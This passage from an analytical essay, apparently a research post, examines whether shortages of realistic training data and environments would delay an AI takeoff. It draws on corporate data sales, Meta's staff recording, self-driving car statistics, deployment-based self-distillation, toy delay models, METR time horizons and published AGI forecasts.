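The largest known archive came from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction with a bid of $10 million, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million, as Bomey reported in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). The archive holds about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, so Google is paying less than two cents per message. It also contains audits, financial databases and project documents, which could help connect conversations with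 their results.

The flight attendants' union and 121 federal lawmakers objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google. Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026) reports that a judge approved it on November 17, after Google agreed to remove identifying details and exclude several kinds of record. The excluded medical data on employees would add little to training AI systems for most office work, but the excluded safety and disciplinary records would have shown where the work went wrong. Privacy protections can therefore remove some of the feedback that makes real records valuable.

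A bankrupt airline has no competitive advantage left to protect, so the sale doesn't show that healthy firms will sell. Brokers are now approaching operating companies too. WIRED reviewed pitches offering one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The pitches don't show how many companies accepted. The founder of Warmly, an AI startup, turned down up to $300,000 from Mercor shortly after announcing the company's sale to HubSpot, and also turned down several similar approaches, 科创板日报 reported.

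It is also unclear how much the records help. MIT Technology Review noted in October that no company had released tests comparing training on real-world data with the alternatives, according to Newsroom America. Nick Heiner, who leads Surge AI's work on practice environments, said that one company's Slack history could be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars combined if its conversations had enough variety and depth.

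Meta's attempt to record its own staff is closer to Forethought's plan. In April 2026, the company began installing software on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026). Meta wanted its models to learn ordinary computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus. At first, employees could not opt out, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried the software would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared they were training their replacements.

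Meta paused the programme in June, as Stan reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). An engineer had discovered that people across the company could see the recordings, including private conversations. The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta has not said whether it used the data to train any model. Meta had full control of the computers but got only a few months of recordings. Well-paid volunteers would probably object less, but the people most worried about replacement may be the least willing to volunteer.

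### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have had far more simulated and real practice than any office agent. Transformer cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare the development of self-driving cars with that of AlphaZero. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of self-play. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took decades because safety and practical constraints slowed each round.

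In 2020, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, reported that its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. Simulation let its engineers replay a dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes. But the company still needed real roads to find situations its engineers had not imagined, and to learn how people behave around a car with nobody at the wheel. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver and were carrying paying passengers in several US cities.

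Simulation also can't prove that the cars are safe, because the simulator might be wrong about the very situations that cause deaths. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate, the chance of no deaths in *m* million miles would be roughly

*e^(−0.012m)*

Cars with an average death rate would have about a 5% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need about that many real miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its self-driving cars had a lower death rate than average. A more sample-efficient algorithm could learn to drive in fewer miles, but it would not shorten this test. Minor crashes are much more common, so the company could gather evidence about those sooner.

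The delay for office work will probably be shorter than it was for self-driving cars, because a bad turn can kill someone, while a person can usually correct a bad draft before it does any harm. However, less harmful mistakes don't guarantee faster learning. A driver finds out about most mistakes within seconds, but a company that enters the wrong market may not find out for years.

### Learning from deployment

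Deployment gives a model realistic practice without anyone building an environment. The inputs, tools, tasks, consequences and customer reactions are all real, although someone still has to turn the reactions into a training signal. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing goes to running models for users, and complains that this work currently does almost nothing to improve the models. Deployment is also the only one of these methods that produces the third kind of feedback, because people respond to the model's own actions.

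A model can learn from its context within a session, but storing everything there takes too much memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, uses 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a job that generated 10 million tokens would need 3.2 terabytes. The model's weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per training token. Long-term learning therefore requires a way to compress the useful lessons into the weights.

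Training a model to predict the whole transcript of a session would be a poor way to do this, since people don't get better at a job by memorising every conversation. Patel prefers on-policy self-distillation, in which a model that has been through the session teaches a copy that has not:

1. The model works through a session and accumulates a context *c* of instructions, files, errors and corrections.
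2. The same model without that context, the student, attempts a task *x* and produces a sequence of tokens *y*.
3. At each token, the training program calculates which next tokens the student considers likely, and which ones the teacher (the model with *c*) considers likely.
4. The program changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

A common version minimises

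*Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ teacher(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) )*

where *y₍<t₎* is the student's attempt up to that point and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the model learned during a session that the finance department must approve every refund. When the next refund comes up, the teacher gives a 90% chance to asking for approval and 10% to paying at once, while the student does the reverse. The divergence is about 1.76, so training changes the student's behaviour here. Where the two already agree, the divergence is zero and training changes little.

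This method needs no verifier and gives a signal at every token instead of one score at the end. It works less well after the student makes an early mistake, because the teacher would never have reached that point. Patel mentions a possible remedy in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards.

The student can learn only what the teacher picked up during the session. If the teacher drew the wrong lesson, distillation preserves the error. The session also can't teach the model about results that arrive later. Patel imagines an AI that works beside someone for a week, then distils what it learned if that person approves. But a lawyer might approve a week's work on a case that the firm loses a year later.

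Cursor has shown that learning from deployment can work commercially when feedback is quick and plentiful. Its Tab model, which suggests edits as a programmer types, learns to predict which edits users will accept, using over 400 million requests a day. Composer, described earlier, also learns from live use. Both models learn a shared skill from many users. Patel wrote in June 2026 that nobody had yet seen models learn different things for different users from deployment, because one session contains enough data for a person to learn from but too little for current training methods. He suggested this might change by the end of 2027.

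Relying on deployment concedes much of Reed's argument, because models then get their practice from the economy, at the economy's speed. It also requires customers to let AI companies train on their work, which many contracts now forbid. But deployment has an advantage over recording people in advance if jobs change as AI takes over parts of them, a possibility Reed credits Herbie Bradley with suggesting. A deployed model would practise the new version of a job, which earlier recordings wouldn't show.

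## How much delay the need for realism would cause

The dispute between Forethought and Reed is largely about time. According to Transformer, one side expects AI to start transforming the world within months of taking over its own research, while the other thinks this could take five years, 20 years or longer. They disagree about how long each delay would last and whether it would shrink as AI improves.

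### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose an AI company takes 12 months to build the first successor, and each later generation takes 0.7 times as long as the one before because better AIs do faster research. Step *n* then takes

*Tₙ = 12 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ months*

and the first *N* steps together take

*12 × (1 − 0.7ᴺ) / (1 − 0.7) months*

Ten steps take about 39 months. All later steps add about one more month in total, because the sum cannot exceed 12/0.3 = 40 months. No company could finish infinitely many generations in 40 months, so the model is useful only for the early steps.

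The need for realism could lengthen these steps in several ways:

- A proportional handicap multiplies every step by the same number *k*, so all generations together take *40k* months. If every step takes 50% longer, the total is 60 months. Each step is still 0.7 times as long as the one before, so progress still accelerates.
- A fixed wait adds *s* months of real-world work that nobody can hurry, so step *n* takes *12 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ + s*. With a wait of 3 months, ten steps take about 69 months. The pace levels off near one step every 3 months, however good the AI becomes.
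- A growing handicap multiplies the delay by a further factor *g* at each step, so step *n* takes *12 × (0.7g)ⁿ⁻¹*. Progress accelerates only if *g* is below 1/0.7, or about 1.43. At exactly 1/0.7, every step takes 12 months.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Ten steps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 2.9 months | 0.5 months | 39 months |
| Every step 50% longer | 18 months | 4.3 months | 0.7 months | 58 months |
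| 3 months added to every step | 15 months | 5.9 months | 3.5 months | 69 months |
| Handicap grows by 1/0.7 each time | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |

The fixed wait matters more if AI research starts out faster. If the first step took 4 months instead of 12, ten steps would take 13 months. Making each step 50% longer would add only about 6 months, but a 3-month wait at each step would still add 30 months.

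A company could reduce the delay by collecting real data while its AIs worked on software. If the two overlapped completely, each step would take as long as the slower of them, and ten steps would take about 48 months instead of 69. But this works only if the company knows, before it finishes building one generation, what data the next will need.

### Why Forethought expects a proportional handicap

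Forethought expects AI to lose the benefit of human examples and of human writing about its methods. It argues that this makes each step harder by roughly the same amount, because every later generation also has to manage without them. It says each step could take 50% longer, and it would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It expects AI to then automate most work in competitive industries within another year.

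A rough calculation shows how a 50% handicap could arise. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate past software progress, and Forethought concedes that much of this progress may have come from better data. In the small-model experiment described earlier, newer data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, so data account for about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If data improved half as fast as before and recipes improved at their old rate, overall progress would run at two-thirds of its old speed, and every step would take about 50% longer.

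On the same figures, progress would take more than twice as long only if data improved at less than about a quarter of its old speed. If data stopped improving, progress would take nearly three times as long. The split is rough, but Forethought's estimate clearly depends on AI continuing to find better training material after it overtakes human experts.

The assumption that the handicap stays the same is less plausible if successors need practice on ever longer tasks. Checking a week's work may take a day, but finding out whether a year-long research programme was worthwhile may take years. If each generation has to wait longer for feedback than the last, the handicap grows and may cancel the acceleration.

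Forethought is less confident about the period before the explosion. It thinks data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how widely skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks. In the model, this delay would lengthen the first step without affecting the later ones. Forethought also accepts that a shortage of chips, rather than data, could prevent an explosion altogether, because some improvements to algorithms work better only when training uses more computing power.

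### Why Reed expects years

Reed expects the wait for real-world results to remain even as AI gets better at research. Reed also told Transformer that AI research itself involves many skills that take real experience to learn, such as coordinating dozens of research programmes, running huge computing clusters and producing chips. Reed thinks the delays in collecting the missing data would together lengthen the takeoff by several years.

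The fixed-wait model fits this argument, and ten waits of 3 months add two and a half years. But the total depends on how many generations need outside data. An AI company can get much of the feedback for research in-house, so several generations might not have to wait. The company could then collect most of the outside data once, near the end.

The delay also depends on whether AI learns different kinds of work at the same time. Reed suggests that AI companies may take over industries one by one to get the data. If each of ten industries took 4 months, learning them in turn would take 40 months, while learning them all at once would take 4. Forethought's plan to record workers assumes that companies can do most of this in parallel, which would require many firms to cooperate at once.

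### Lambert's argument from friction

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will help improve itself without causing a fast takeoff. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. In the model, that means steps of roughly equal length, as when the handicap grows by a factor of 1/0.7 each time.

One reason is that AI can automate only narrow parts of research. An agent can lower a model's loss, but researchers have to balance many goals, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, generated excitement but never changed Lambert's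 work as a researcher.

Another reason is that extra agents become less useful. A researcher may benefit greatly from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day, and similar models tend to suggest similar ideas. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design:

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)*

Here *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel and *n* is the number of workers. If *p* is 90%, ten agents make the work 5.3 times as fast, but 10,000 agents make it only about 10 times as fast, because the remaining 10% still takes as long as before. Lambert adds that people will still decide which projects get expensive computing power, but considers this a smaller source of friction.

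Only the first of these reasons is mainly about realism. Better environments might teach an agent to balance many goals, but they wouldn't remove disputes over chips or make 10,000 similar agents think differently from one another. Even if Lambert is right that takeoff will be slow, unrealistic training may not be the main cause.

Evidence from the companies is mixed. Mowshowitz reports that METR's study of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That counts against Lambert, though Anthropic's redactions make the finding hard to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company's overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its growing output of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

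### Are better environments already part of the trend?

In 2025, some people expected AI progress to jump once companies replaced their poor training environments with good ones. Greenblatt disagreed in the Redwood Research essay mentioned earlier, arguing that better environments had probably already driven much of the progress since late 2024. A steady trend consists of many improvements that can each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them. Without these improvements, progress would have slowed. Putting more effort into environments would also leave companies with less for other work that was nearly as valuable.

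Greenblatt thought advances that clearly broke the trend were rare, with perhaps two in the previous 20 years: large-scale deep learning and possibly the scaling up of models that learn by predicting text. Greenblatt also saw no reason for a sudden jump when AI became able to build environments. AI would help people build mediocre environments before it could do nearly all of the work itself, so the benefit should arrive gradually. The cheap but faulty AI-built environments described earlier fit that prediction.

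The prediction of steady progress has been less accurate. METR's time horizon measures AI ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. According to Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), this horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but the doubling time fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was about 3.6 months, or 110 days, by November 2026. That is about 20% faster than in 2025 and almost twice as fast as the historical rate.

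Ajeya Cotra was also surprised, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, her median forecast was that the best model would reach a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% reliability by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Better environments may not have caused this acceleration. Reinforcement learning does seem to have played a part, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

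### The 24-hour threshold

Greenblatt also guessed that AI would be able to build good environments mostly by itself in perhaps three years, or around 2028. A new class of high-quality environment might take human engineers a few days to build, so an AI would probably need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to read such a figure. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from those times. The 80% horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 80%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people timed on them were new to the project.

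*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. Going from 25 minutes to 24 hours takes almost six doublings, so the horizon would have to double about every 187 days to get there in three years. That is close to the 2024 rate, and AI has since progressed much faster.

METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came out on November 20, 2026. Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. At the current rate, models would then reach the threshold in about six months.

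*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a higher estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for September 2026. This figure comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from direct measurement by METR.

Both estimates are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions about the human times, but that the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Still, unless progress slows sharply, AI will reach Greenblatt's threshold well before 2028 and may already have done so.

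But the threshold was meant to show when AI could build environments, and that seems further away. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An evaluation is much like a training environment, since both need worthwhile tasks and a reliable way to score them. Inventing an evaluation that METR finds useful may be harder than building one more coding environment, but the result suggests that a model can have a long horizon on tidy tasks and still be unable to build good environments.

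Horizons are also much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. At 80% reliability, Naam's benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal research, which would be about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares the same models, and some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's agents can handle longer tasks at lower reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models.

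Time horizons grew faster than Greenblatt guessed, but the guess about AI-built environments was not clearly wrong. Greenblatt had called a 24-hour time horizon a minimum requirement for building environments, so AI could reach it and still be unable to build them.

### What published forecasts assume

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In this kind of scenario, AI quickly builds its successor's training environments, so the need for realism causes little delay.

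In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. If that pace continued, everything would take 54% longer, which is close to Forethought's example, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, which would put the takeoff at roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. They did not attribute the shortfall to training environments.

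The same group's later forecasts use the AI Futures Model. It predicts when AI will automate coding, based on the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group sets the amount of effective compute required using METR's time horizons, the speed-up AI gives programmers or AI companies' revenue. A shortage of good environments could therefore affect the forecast only indirectly, by slowing the growth of effective compute or raising the amount required.

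In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's report on Anthropic. They estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on its AIs alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

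They checked this date with several methods, including extrapolating AI's research judgment and how much AI helps researchers. Their summary of these methods doesn't mention a separate allowance for data or environments. The table below shows how such an allowance would change three of the dates. The last column adds 9 months, assuming a company has to build three more generations and wait 3 months for real-world data each time.

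| Method | Published date | 50% longer | Twice as long | 9 months added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | April 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research judgment, allowing for uncertainty | September 2027 | February 2028 | July 2028 | June 2028 |
| Extrapolation of AI's help to researchers | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 | Early 2030 | Spring 2029 |

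A proportional slowdown barely changes the earliest date because so little time is left to stretch. A fixed wait changes it much more. The same is true in a toy model by Tom Davidson that Lifland and colleagues also used. In that model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software progress can accelerate without more chips. Doubling that time would add one year, whereas ten 3-month waits would add two and a half years.

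These adjustments may double-count some of the delay. Companies already spend time and money on environments, and forecasts based on recent progress include that time and money, as Greenblatt argued. The forecast dates should change only for additional difficulties, such as having to replace human examples or wait longer for results. Forecasts for automating AI research may therefore need only a small correction. Forecasts for the rest of the economy may need a larger one, because less of the recent progress they extrapolate from involved collecting feedback from other people's workplaces.
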